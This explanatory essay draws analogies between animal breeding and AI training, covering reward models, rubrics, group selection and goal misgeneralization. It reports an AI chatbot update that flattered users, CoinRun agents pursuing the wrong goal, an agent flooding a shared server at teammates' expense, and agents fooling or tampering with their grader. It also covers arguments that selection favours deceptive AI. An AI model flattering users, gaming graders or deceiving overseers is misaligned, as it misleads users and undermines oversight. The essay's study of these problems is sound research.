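This last step can turn a mild preference into a nearly universal habit. Suppose people choose a flattering answer over an equally useful plain one 60% of the time. A reward model that has learned this perfectly will score the flattering answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher. Now suppose the language model starts out equally likely to give either answer, and training maximizes the average score minus β times a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to one. If β is 0.1, the odds of flattery rise by a factor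 of (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58, and the model flatters 98% of the time.

A 60% preference for flattery could mean that everyone slightly prefers it, or that 60% of people always want it and 40% never do. The comparisons also can't distinguish these cases, so the reward model learns the same score in both. In the second case, a chatbot trained on that score displeases 40% of its users almost every time.

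### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what OpenAI thinks went wrong.

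OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes intended to improve the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In selection-index terms, the new component reduced the influence of the others and partly measured agreeableness.

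Before the release, automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour gave good results, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the user trial was positive.

The user trial was less independent than it appeared, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward. If people tend to reward agreement, a model that has learned to agree will do well in both training and testing. People can also rate an answer within seconds but may need months to find out whether it was good advice. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier post in which OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

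This is OpenAI's own early assessment. It includes no experiment that removed one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the new signal contributed. The hidden instructions that ChatGPT gives the model may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reports a hacker's claim that these instructions had changed, and OpenAI says it reduced much of the harm by editing them before it restored the older model. Flattery can also develop without human judges. Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic models learned to follow other people's suggestions from a reward based only on correct answers.

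OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already had a rule against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune that the update clearly contradicted this rule. The rule had as little effect as the one about French Bulldogs' nostrils, and probably for the same reason, that too little of the selection depended on it. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when user trials look good.

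### Treating a written objective as evidence

People write objectives with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a machine should treat a written reward function as evidence of what its designer wants, reliable only in the situations the designer was considering. In other situations, the machine should act cautiously. The central assumption is that designers tend to write objectives that produce good behaviour in the environment they designed for.

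To see how the inference works, suppose a designer wants a robot to cross a field by either six squares of dirt or four squares of grass. Her objective subtracts 1 point for each dirt square and 3 for each grass square. The dirt route loses 6 points and the grass route loses 12, so the robot takes the dirt. The field has no red squares, so she has never thought about them, and her objective subtracts nothing for them.

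The robot considers four things she might want and at first treats them as equally likely. Three of them differ only in the value of red squares. In the fourth, the penalty for grass is 1, so the grass route would be better, with a penalty of 4 points instead of 6.

Suppose the designer had to choose between an objective that leads the robot onto dirt and one that leads it onto grass, and that her chance of choosing correctly follows the logistic function. If the true penalty for grass is 3, the chance that she would write the dirt objective is 1 / (1 + e^−6), or 99.8%. If the true penalty is 1, the chance is 1 / (1 + e^2), or 12%. Dividing each figure by the total for all four possibilities gives the probabilities in the table. The robot then goes to a new field, where it can cross three dirt squares and two red ones, or take a longer route over eight dirt squares.

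| What the designer may want | Probability | Short route, with red squares | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red squares cost nothing, as written | 32% | −3 | −8 |
| Red squares are lava and cost 20 each | 32% | −43 | −8 |
| Red squares are treasure and earn 20 each | 32% | +37 | −8 |
| Grass costs only 1 | 4% | −3 | −8 |

A robot that follows the written objective literally takes the short route. A robot that maximizes the average does too, because the possible lava and the possible treasure cancel out and leave an average of −3. A cautious robot compares the worst cases, −43 for the short route and −8 for the long one, and takes the long one. The designer's objective was no evidence about red squares, but it was good evidence about grass, because she would have written a different one if she had viewed grass differently.

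Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated landscape where lava appeared only after the designer had written the objective. A robot using the method entered the lava less often than one that followed the objective literally, even when the designer had given it no way to recognize lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first had to label every square as one of the three familiar types of ground. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The labels also made it harder for the robot using the method to work out which objectives fitted the designer's and how uncertain to be about them.

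The main drawback of caution is that the robot avoids treasure as well as lava. The method also fails if none of the possibilities it considers is close to what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) took up this approach.

A show judge could read a breed standard the same way. The people who wrote that the muzzle should be "short" had in mind the dogs they knew. If today's dogs have much shorter muzzles, the word is weak evidence that the writers would have wanted them, and the cautious choice is a dog within the old range. Thumbs-up ratings are similarly limited because they come from conversations with existing models, so they give little guidance about answers far more flattering than any those models gave. A later section covers what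 happens when training pushes a reward model's score too far.

### Written principles and scoring rubrics

A developer can give judges a written standard instead of asking them for an overall impression. Some standards are general principles, like those in the Model Spec. Others are rubrics, which list what a good answer to one question should contain, often with a weight for each item. The judge is usually another language model, which checks the items one at a time.

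A rubric for answers to a question about chest pain might give five points for advising emergency care, one for explaining the possible causes and one for a kind tone. A warm, reassuring answer that leaves out the emergency advice scores at most two points out of seven, though it might have impressed a judge asked only how good it was. The rubric is a selection index for answers, so its items and weights need to be chosen with the same care.

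*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on rubric scores with models trained on a single overall rating from a language-model judge. The best rubric method gave relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. HealthBench uses rubrics for marking, which may favour a model trained on them, so the smaller gain on science questions is perhaps the better guide to the general benefit. Rubrics also made small judge models agree better with the preferred judgements, presumably because checking one item is easier than assessing a whole answer.

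Rubrics can supplement fixed rules as well as replace overall ratings. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which combining checkable rewards for closed questions with rubric rewards for open ones did better than either alone. It also describes work that used rubrics to penalize faulty steps in mathematical reasoning that still reached the right answer. DeepSeek-AI's original reward could not have caught these errors, because it did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

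A rubric gives a reliable score only if its items are marked accurately. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) proposes separating the items that a program can check from those that need judgement. For items a program can check, a language model finds the relevant part of the answer and a fixed rule determines whether it is correct. A language-model judge marks only the remaining items. This leaves fewer places where a persuasive style can influence the score.

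Rubrics don't remove human bias, because somebody still has to choose the items. A breed standard is a kind of rubric, and a judge who applied the American Bulldog standard perfectly would still reward an extremely short face. Judges who work without a list can notice a fault nobody thought to include. OpenAI's expert testers, for example, sensed a problem that none of its measurements had caught. A developer can ask some judges an open question, such as what seems wrong with the new version, and turn the answers that recur into items to score.

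It also helps to choose who judges, and when, with the likely bias in mind. Someone who has heard only Pugs breathe should hear a longer-muzzled dog before grading a Pug's breathing. A user who liked a chatbot's advice when they received it can be asked about it again a month later, after acting on it.

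## Choosing whether to select individuals or groups

A judge usually scores dogs or chatbot answers one at a time. This works if each candidate's score depends only on that candidate, but animals that live together affect one another. A hen lays fewer eggs if her companions peck her or keep her from the feeder, so her egg count depends partly on their genes. Geneticists call the effect of one individual's genes on a companion's trait an indirect (or social) genetic effect. When these effects are large, it matters whether a breeder selects individual hens or whole cages.

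### When the best individuals make a worse flock

The geneticist Bruce Griffing worked out in 1967 how such effects alter the response to selection. In his model every animal has two genetic values. The direct value, D, is the effect of its genes on its own trait, and the social value, S, is their effect on the trait of each companion. In a group of n animals, one animal's measured trait is:

P = D + (the S values of its n − 1 companions, added up) + E

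E is the part that genes don't explain. A breeder who picks the hens with the highest P mostly picks hens with a high D. Those hens also pass on their S, and their daughters will have to live with one another. The full effect of a hen's genes on a flock is therefore:

T = D + (n − 1)S

If the companions are unrelated, selecting the best individuals changes the flock's average in proportion to the covariance between P and T:

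Cov(P, T) = Var(D) + (n − 1)Cov(D, S)

Suppose Var(D) is 1 and Cov(D, S) is −0.15, so that hens with good genes for their own laying tend to reduce their companions' laying. Then each unit that selection adds to D lowers S by 0.15. In cages of 4, the average daughter gains one unit from her own genes and loses 0.15 to each of three companions, for a net gain of 0.55. In cages of 12, she loses 1.65 to her eleven companions, for a net loss of 0.65. The net effect is negative in cages of eight or more, where a breeder can select the best layers every year and still lower the flock's average.

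Selecting whole cages avoids this reversal. A cage's average is the average T of its hens plus non-genetic effects, so cages with high averages tend to contain hens with a high T. The covariance that drives the response is:

Cov(cage average, T) = Var(T) × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

Here r is the relatedness of the hens in a cage, which is 0 for unrelated hens and 0.25 for half-sisters. A variance can't be negative, so in this model the response can't be negative either, provided the daughters live in cages of the same size.

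To compare the two methods, we also use invented values of 0.04 for Var(S) and 2 for the variance of E. The table gives the change in the flock's average per generation at a selection intensity of 1.

| What the breeder selects | Cages of 4 | Cages of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Best hens, unrelated companions | +0.31 | −0.35 |
| Best hens, half-sister companions | +0.31 | +0.08 |
| Best cages of unrelated hens | +0.15 | +0.34 |
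| Best cages of half-sisters | +0.24 | +0.81 |

Whether group or individual selection works better depends on cage size. In cages of 4, social effects are small, and selecting individuals is faster because a cage's average hides the differences between its members. In cages of 12, selecting groups is faster. Housing relatives together helps group selection at both sizes because sisters share genes, which makes cages differ more from one another. It also makes individual selection work in the large cages, though only barely, since a hen from an aggressive family then lives with aggressive sisters who lower her own egg count.

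### The Purdue hens

In 1982, William Muir of Purdue University began group selection on a line of White Leghorn laying hens. He housed each cock's daughters together in one cage and kept or rejected each family as a whole (Muir 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*). Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%, and average survival over the year rose from 169 to 348 days.

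Egg production rose from 91 to 237 eggs per hen housed. This measure divides the eggs by the number of hens at the start, so early deaths lower it. Most of the increase came from hens living longer. Their rate of lay also rose, from 52 to 68 eggs per 100 days alive, but without that rise, the longer lives alone would have brought production to about 181 eggs. Survival improved very quickly, with most of the gain coming by the third generation.

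Muir kept an unselected control line, but in single-bird cages, where 9.1% of the hens died in the sixth generation. The selected hens in shared cages were by then dying at about the same rate as unselected hens living alone. The control can't show how many unselected hens would have died in shared cages that year, so better conditions could account for some of the fall from 68%. The 1998 review by Muir and Craig also gives different starting figures for the programme, which adds to the uncertainty about the exact size of the improvement.

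A later trial provides stronger evidence because it compared the lines side by side. In cages of 12, 89% of the commercial hens died, compared with 54% of the controls and 20% of the group-selected hens. No hen died of cannibalism in the single cages, because each hen lived alone. The company had been selecting its hens in conditions where cannibalism could not occur.

The experiment Muir reported in 1996 compared group selection with no selection, but popular accounts often describe a neater experiment. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* recounts that Muir bred one line from the best hen in each cage and another from the best cages, and that the first became a "nation of psychopaths". The commercial hens in the later trial did come from individual selection, but a company had selected them in single cages as part of its own programme. They support the general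 point, but they don't provide a controlled comparison between individual and group selection.

An earlier trial of group selection in hens had failed. Those hens had trimmed beaks, which do less damage, so peaceful and aggressive families probably differed too little in deaths or egg production for selection to have much effect. Individual records can similarly hide social effects, which may be one reason the poultry index that penalized flightiness produced flightier birds.

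### Selecting for social value without selecting whole cages

Keeping whole families can make inbreeding build up quickly. If a breeder has 120 hens in ten cages of half-sisters and keeps only the best cage, all the mothers of the next generation are half-sisters. Keeping three cages slows the inbreeding but lowers the selection intensity from about 1.5 to 1.1.

The alternative is to estimate D and S separately and put both into a selection index. A breeder can estimate them from ordinary weight records, as long as somebody writes down which birds lived together. If a bird's companions tend to grow poorly, and so do the companions of its relatives in other cages, the family probably has a low social value.

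Muir tested the idea in Japanese quail and published the results in 2005. He selected two lines for weight at six weeks over 23 rounds, one on direct values only and the other on an index of direct and social values. The second line gained 0.52 grams a round, while the first lost 0.10 grams. Each figure has a standard error of 0.25 grams, so the first line's loss is not a clear change. The difference between the lines is less than twice its standard error, so the evidence on weight is suggestive at best. The second line also did better on mortality, which rose over time in the first line but not in the second.

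In 2013 Muir, Piter Bijma and Allan Schinckel reported a second quail experiment, in which they selected on a combination of each bird's own performance and its group's. Weight rose by 1.30 grams a generation when the birds lived with relatives and by 0.13 grams when they lived with random companions. Griffing's model predicts a difference in this direction, and the responses did not differ significantly from those the theory predicted. The researchers also calculated from their estimates that a criterion giving the group's performance only 20% of the weighting would do nearly as well as the best possible one. Such a criterion is useful because it draws parents from more families than pure group selection does.

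### What group selection did to flour beetles

Selecting among groups favors any trait that raises a group's score, including traits the breeder would not have chosen. In the best-known example, the biologist Michael Wade selected among many separate populations of red flour beetles every 37 days (Wade 1976, *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*). In one treatment, the populations with the most adults founded the next set of populations, and in another, those with the fewest did. In a control series, Wade did not select among populations, so only competition among the beetles within each one could change them.

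The treatments diverged within three or four generations. After nine rounds, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 adults and those selected for small size 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014).

The control populations meanwhile fell from over 200 adults to about 50. Selection for large populations therefore prevented most of a decline that individual selection would otherwise have caused, but it did not raise populations above their starting size. Cannibalism probably contributed to the decline. A beetle that eats eggs gets a meal and removes competitors, so the habit can spread within a population even as it reduces the number of beetles. Luyten, MacPherson and Stevens studied a related flour beetle whose high- and low-cannibalism strains have stayed distinct for more than two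 decades without selection to maintain the difference. Cannibalism is clearly heritable in that species and has dramatic effects on population size.

*The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (Yudkowsky, 2007) made the experiment famous outside biology. Before 1966, some biologists believed that predators limit their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. Yudkowsky presents Wade's small populations as the test of this belief. The beetles did not restrain their breeding, and the adults came to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae". He concludes that people who expected restraint had mistaken the solution they would like for the one selection would produce.

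Wade's own findings are more mixed. In his 1976 summary, he attributed the differences in population size to changes in fecundity, development time, body weight and cannibalism, and he did not single out female larvae. He later measured nine traits in the beetles. As a group, the populations selected for small size showed no common weakness that could explain their low numbers, but five of the nine traits differed significantly among these populations. Some had more cannibalism than the controls, some developed more slowly, and some laid fewer eggs. Wade's explanation was that a population can be small for many different reasons.

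So small populations could result from either cannibalism or lower fecundity. The beetles that laid fewer eggs look a little like the restrained breeders the early biologists had hoped for, although they may simply have been unhealthy. Yudkowsky's warning still holds, and this correction may strengthen it. A breeder who selects only for small populations can't tell in advance which trait will produce them, and replicate lines selected by the same criterion may differ.

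Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected that the beetles prove the opposite of what he claims, since Wade selected for small populations and got them. They are right that group selection can work. A comment on *Group selection update* (2010) makes the more careful claim that Wade showed group selection in the laboratory, but its importance in nature is still disputed. Yudkowsky could agree, because his essay accepts that group selection is possible and argues that the necessary conditions are rare. The objection doesn't address his point about the beetles, which is about how they met the criterion.

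### Keeping the groups distinct

Those conditions matter less to breeders than to naturalists, because breeders can arrange them. *Multilevel selection* (Goodnight, 2005) lists a dozen laboratory studies of group selection, on beetles, cress, rats, hens and microbes. All of them found a significant response, usually larger than the classical models would suggest. The list probably makes group selection look slightly more effective than it is, because its only hen study is Muir's 1996 experiment and it omits the failed trial on hens with trimmed beaks.

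Goodnight discusses two reasons for the strong responses. In the early models, individuals from all the chosen groups mix before forming new ones, which removes most of the differences between groups. Wade instead founded each new population from a single old one, so the differences could build up over many rounds. The early models also assume that gene effects add up. If a trait depends on particular combinations of individuals, a group that stays together can pass on the combination, whereas choosing the best individuals breaks it up.

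Goodnight also uses this to reinterpret a famous rule. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed that a costly helpful trait can spread if

cost / benefit < r

where r is the relatedness between the helper and those it helps. Goodnight argues that r is better understood as the share of the variation that lies between groups. Putting relatives together raises that share, but other processes can raise it too. This takes some of the heat out of the argument over whether the Purdue experiment was "really" group selection or kin selection. Muir selected groups, and the groups were families, and the table above suggests that each of these helped.

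Mixing between groups can quickly undo the advantage. Yudkowsky describes a simulation in which helpful individuals lost 3% of their fitness by helping, groups had 25 members, and newcomers from other groups replaced 20% of the dead. Helpful and selfish types both persisted. When groups had 50 members, the selfish type took over completely.

Goldsby and colleagues studied the same problem with digital organisms, which are short computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. They ran 400 groups at a time. An organism that performed one of five logic tasks ran two to four times as fast, depending on the task, so it could copy itself sooner. Individuals therefore did best by performing the task that sped them up most. The researchers wanted groups that performed all five. At regular intervals, they drew random sets of five groups and copied the group in each set whose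 members performed the widest variety of tasks.

The average group performed 0.77 kinds of task with individual rewards alone, 4.46 with group selection alone, and 4.51 with both. In a harsher version, every task slowed down the organism that performed it, so individual selection acted against performing tasks while group selection favored it. Groups still performed 3.66 kinds of task on average.

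Movement between groups lowered the result more than infrequent comparisons did. When 5% of new organisms went into a different group from their parent, the result under both kinds of selection fell from 4.51 to 2.99, and at 20% it fell to 2.05. Making the interval between contests ten times as long lowered the average from 4.71 to 3.85. These are simulations with a simple set of tasks, so the exact figures won't carry over to hens. They do suggest that a breeding programme will probably still work if breeders compare groups less often, but may fail if they mix families carelessly.

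### Individual and team rewards for AI agents

Developers face a similar choice when they use reinforcement learning to train several AI agents together. They can reward each agent for its own results, or give every agent the team's score.

Suppose six agents share a server for testing code, and one discovers that submitting each job many times gets its work through faster. It finishes three more tasks a day, and each of the other five finishes one fewer. Rewarding each agent for its own work makes the habit more likely. Once all six have it, each gains three tasks and loses five, so the team does worse than before. This is Griffing's result with agents in place of hens. A team reward would have discouraged the first agent, because its habit reduced the team's output by two tasks a day.

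A team reward gives little information about each agent's contribution. If the six agents' results vary equally and independently, one agent's work explains only a sixth of the variation in the team's score. When the team does well, an agent that did nothing useful gets the same reward as the one that did most of the work, so training needs many more trials to tell them apart. Breeders lose information in the same way when they select every hen from a cage that did well, including the poor layers.

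One remedy is to reward each agent for the difference between the team's score and an estimate of what the team would have scored with a standard agent in its place. For the agent that floods the server, the difference is 3 − 5 = −2, so training discourages the habit. The other agents' luck largely cancels out. This difference corresponds to T in Griffing's model, the agent's direct effect plus its effects on all the others. But estimating the score with a replacement requires extra runs or a good model of how the team would perform.

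A team reward also reflects only the harm done within the team. If two teams share the server and each earns its own score, a whole team can again gain by flooding the server and harming the other team. Likewise, a breeder who selects whole cages does not select against hens that disturb the cage next door. The unit of selection should be large enough to include everyone the behavior harms.

Selecting groups instead of individuals has no advantage when candidates can't affect one another. For example, DeepSeek-AI's training ranked 16 answers to the same question against each other, but no answer could make another one worse.

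### Matching the unit and the conditions to the use

The general rule is to select in the same kinds of groups and conditions in which people will use the result. Group size should match, since the same hens can improve a cage of 4 and do serious harm in a cage of 12. Which companions the animals have can matter just as much.

In experiments published in 1990, Goodnight kept two species of flour beetle together in small communities. He selected whole communities for high or low values of one trait at a time, either the population size of one species or the rate at which its beetles left. All four traits, two in each species, responded. When he separated the species and measured each alone, the differences between the high and low lines disappeared. When he gave each selected species an unselected partner of the other species, the differences in leaving came back but those in population size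 did not. For population size, he had therefore selected a property of the pair.

The same could happen with a team of agents trained together. If a developer plans to replace one of them, or to let customers mix agents from different companies, the agents should train with a changing set of partners, and the final test should include partners that none of them has trained with.

The conditions of use that selection should match may differ from current practice. A breeder who hopes to remove a safeguard has to select without it. Many farms trim hens' beaks, for example, but trimming hides the behaviour that makes it necessary, so a line bred from trimmed hens might need trimming forever. Muir selected in shared cages, and the survival of his hens led him to suggest that farmers could stop trimming beaks. Selecting without a safeguard means accepting many deaths in the first few generations.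 Agents in a simulation can make the same mistakes with much less harm.

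## Finding selection pressures that nobody intended

Beak trimming also affects which hens live long enough to breed. People often select this way without meaning to. If they kill, discard or withdraw individuals with an inherited trait more often than others, the trait tends to become rarer, even if nobody thinks of the survivors as breeding stock.

### Taking the largest fish

Most fisheries take the largest and fastest-growing fish. In 1998 David Conover and Stephan Munch of Stony Brook University began an experiment to find out how this affects later generations. *The response of correlated traits following cessation of fishery-induced selection* (Salinas, Perez and colleagues, 2012) describes the method. The experiment started with six populations of Atlantic silverside, a small marine fish, from New York waters. In each generation, the experimenters measured the fish at 190 days and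 removed 90% of them. In two populations they took the largest fish, so only the smallest tenth bred. In two others they took the smallest, and in the last two they ignored size.

Scientific American reports that taking the largest fish gave the heaviest catch at first. By the fourth generation the advantage had reversed, because the fish left to breed grew slowly, and so did their offspring. After five generations, average weight differed about twofold between populations (Conover, Munch and Arnott, 2009, *Reversal of evolutionary downsizing caused by selective harvest of large fish*). All six populations had the same food and laboratory conditions, so the differences were almost certainly inherited.

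The experimenters then ignored size in all six populations for another five generations. National Geographic's *Human-induced evolution reverses for shrunken fish once fishing stops* reports that the shrunken fish almost returned to normal length at three months of age, but had recovered only about half of the lost length at six months.

Other traits recovered unevenly. In the fifth generation, newly hatched larvae from the populations that had lost their small fish were 6.8% longer than those from the populations that had lost their large ones. By the eleventh, the gap had narrowed to 3.2%. Larval survival over the first ten days recovered fully, but appetite and the number of vertebrae showed no clear recovery. Salinas and colleagues suggest that traits recover when they are closely tied to fitness. Once harvesting ignored size, fish that laid more eggs or had hardier larvae left more descendants,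 but there may have been little pressure on the number of vertebrae.

A similar experiment on zebrafish shows why the choice of comparison matters. *Fisheries-induced life-history changes recover in experimentally harvested fish populations* reports that after ten generations of recovery, lines bred from small and large fish no longer differed in size or growth. But fish from lines harvested at random were 6.4% longer than both. Comparing only the two selected lines would have suggested that both had fully recovered.

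Removing exactly the largest 90% is also harsher than real fishing. In a later simulation of the silverside experiment, realistic harvests produced only 20% to 40% as much change in the same time, but comparable change after 30 generations.

### Elephants without tusks

Ivory hunting removes elephants that have tusks. During Mozambique's civil war, from 1977 to 1992, armies on both sides killed elephants for ivory in Gorongosa National Park. Counts there fell from 2,542 in 1972 to 242 in 2000. *Ivory poaching and the rapid evolution of tusklessness in African elephants* (Campbell-Staton et al., 2021) estimates from old video footage and recent sightings that 18.5% of females had no tusks before the war, compared with 50.9% of those that survived it.

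When a population shrinks this much, the share of tuskless females can rise by chance, so the researchers simulated the decline with equal survival for tusked and tuskless females. The simulations almost never produced such a large rise. The researchers estimated that tuskless females had been about five times as likely to survive as tusked ones. Of the females born after the war, 33% had no tusks, which is still above the pre-war share, although the difference is only just statistically significant.

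There is no record of a tuskless male in the park. The researchers think one variant on the X chromosome causes most of this pattern. A female has two X chromosomes, and a single copy of the variant stops her growing tusks. A male has only one, and if it carries the variant he does not survive. A tuskless mother should therefore pass tusklessness to half her daughters and lose half her sons, which would make two-thirds of her surviving calves female. The observations fit this well. Of 47 daughters of tuskless mothers, 21 had no tusks, and 65.7% of these mothers' young calves were female. But seven of the daughters had one tusk, so other genes or chance events in development probably play a part.

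Under this explanation, if half the mothers are tuskless and half their daughters inherit the trait, about 25% of females in the next generation should lack tusks. The observed share was 33%, but the sample was only 91 elephants, so chance could explain the difference. Without poaching, the share should keep falling by roughly half each generation, provided tuskless mothers have about as many daughters as other mothers do. This makes the 18.5% before the war puzzling, though earlier ivory hunting may explain it.

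Campbell-Staton and colleagues also compared the genomes of 11 tuskless females and seven tusked ones. The strongest candidate on the X chromosome was a region containing *AMELX*, a gene that helps form tooth enamel. In people, losing this region kills males and can stunt women's upper lateral incisors, the teeth that correspond to tusks. A neighbouring gene may cause the deaths, so poaching may have spread a lethal variant because it was inherited along with tusklessness. The researchers also found signs of selection around a second tooth gene, *MEP1a*, on another chromosome, but did not identify the mutation responsible in either place.

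Comparisons with other populations support the idea that poaching plays a role. *Effect of the habitat and tusks on trunk grasping techniques* found that fewer than 5% of elephants were tuskless in Kruger National Park and none were in Etosha, two parks with little poaching. Hunters may also select on tusk size. *Illegal tusk harvest and the decline of tusk size* reports that African elephants' tusks were substantially smaller in 2005–2013 than in the 1960s.

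### A weed that looks like rice

Rice farmers who weed by hand pull up the plants they recognize as weeds. *Hiding in plain sight*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes how this weeding helped barnyard grass, now one of the world's worst agricultural weeds, spread from the Yangtze region of China about 1,000 years ago. The form that mimics rice has side shoots that grow close to the main stem, a green stem base and compact leaves. According to Zhejiang University, the resemblance is strongest in seedlings, which farmers find hard to tell from young rice.

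The Soviet botanist Nikolai Vavilov proposed in the 1930s that weeds could evolve to resemble crops. Williams, in *Genomics Reveals How Humans Can Inadvertently Drive Plant Mimicry*, traces the idea to Vavilov's observations of oats and rye. To test it, Chinese and American researchers recorded the form of 328 samples of barnyard grass and sequenced their genomes. The mimics had descended from ordinary barnyard grass, apparently through a small number of ancestors. Their DNA showed signs of selection in regions containing 87 genes that probably affect a plant's shape, including *LAZY1*, which controls the angle of the side shoots.

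This is good evidence that the change is inherited and that selection favoured it. The evidence that farmers caused the selection is more circumstantial, because genomic data can't show whether they pulled up the other plants. An upright shape might also have helped the grass compete for light in a crowded field. But hand weeding explains why the mimics match rice in several ways at once, including the colour of the stem. The farmers wanted a field without weeds, but they judged each plant by whether it looked like rice.

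### The coin at the end of the level

In machine learning, the environment can create an unintended pressure even if the reward is correct. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward. Going to the coin and going to the end of the level earned the same score, so training didn't favor either habit.

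Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of a game level, then moved the coin. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. In another test, the researchers let it pass through the wall at the end of the level. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, which suggests that it had learned to move right rather than to look for a wall. They call this goal misgeneralization. Unlike in reward hacking, the reward was sound and the agent scored badly on it.

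A success rate alone could have hidden the problem. In the version described in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way still collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The coin often lay on the agent's path, so the agent could collect many coins without looking for them.

Varying the coin's position during training helps. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when only 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. Other tasks need more variety. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within increasingly large areas around the corner. The agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

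*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains mathematically how an agent can finish training with the wrong goal. Suppose the cheese is worth one point and lies in the corner in 99% of training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99 points, and the best possible agent averages 1. If training stops once an agent is within 0.01 of the best score, the result may be the agent that ignores the cheese.

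Their remedy uses regret, the difference between an agent's score in a maze and the best score possible there. The corner-seeking agent has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a regret of one point when it misses cheese elsewhere. A second program searches for mazes with high regret and trains the agent on those, so the rare mazes that expose the wrong goal become common in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralization. In their experiments on small grid worlds, existing versions were more reliable than ordinary training but sometimes failed. The method requires a simulator that can produce situations that expose the wrong goal, and a reward that is correct in those situations.

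More training on the same levels doesn't necessarily help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that when training can't distinguish between two goals, it may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in new situations. The result doesn't predict which goal a particular agent will learn. That depends on which is easier to learn with the training method used, and in CoinRun, moving right was apparently easier than recognizing a coin.

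### Selection among whole models

Companies also select among finished models. They test several versions, release some and withdraw others, and customers then decide which products survive. For example, OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update partly because users in a trial liked it. Traits can pass from one generation to the next if developers build new models from successful old ones or train them on the old models' output.

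In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between companies and between armed forces will favour AI systems that deceive people and gain power. He says natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. "Selfish" here means spreading at other people's expense, intentionally or not. For example, an agent that will break the law when it can avoid getting caught has more ways to succeed than one that never breaks it, so a company that uses the first may outcompete a company that uses the second.

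The argument is conceptual and uses invented stories as illustrations. An obvious objection is that people choose which systems to copy and can select for good behaviour, as the breeders of tame foxes did. Their success would depend largely on whether they can recognize good behaviour when they test for it.

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, explores this in a simulation. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a score on a test of good behaviour and a true value to the world. A belief is deceptive if it scores well but does harm. Models with higher test scores leave more copies of themselves. If ρ is the correlation between score and value, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is:

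1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

This gives 25% when the test is uninformative, 10% when ρ is 0.8, and zero when the test is perfect. With an uninformative test, selection raised the share to about 35%. Selecting more strongly made populations settle faster but hardly changed the final share.

In another version, Eicher drew beliefs from a benign, a neutral and a deceptive group. The benign and deceptive beliefs had equally high test scores on average, so selection mainly removed neutral ones. When 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive group, deceptive beliefs made up about 32% at the end. This comparison probably exaggerates the rise, because the 32% also includes beliefs from the neutral group that score well and do harm. In the most elaborate version, deception fell significantly only when the evaluators improved, the tests changed over time and new beliefs could appear.

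In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model to study when selection would favour AI systems that help people. Helping takes resources that a system could have used to copy itself. But systems that share software can fail together, and people may prefer to restore the ones that helped them. Selection then favours some helpfulness, provided people can identify the helpful systems and the systems can't easily recover on their own.

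In their model, penalties are also unreliable when evaluators make mistakes. A weak penalty does not deter harmful systems, and a very strong one can favour systems that only appear to comply or that evade control. Lo and Zhao cite a real case, a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which about 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. The incident doesn't show that selection among models caused this behaviour. Neither paper measures a trait in successive generations of real models, so it remains a theoretical prediction that tests and markets gradually make deception more common.

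### What to ask before selection begins

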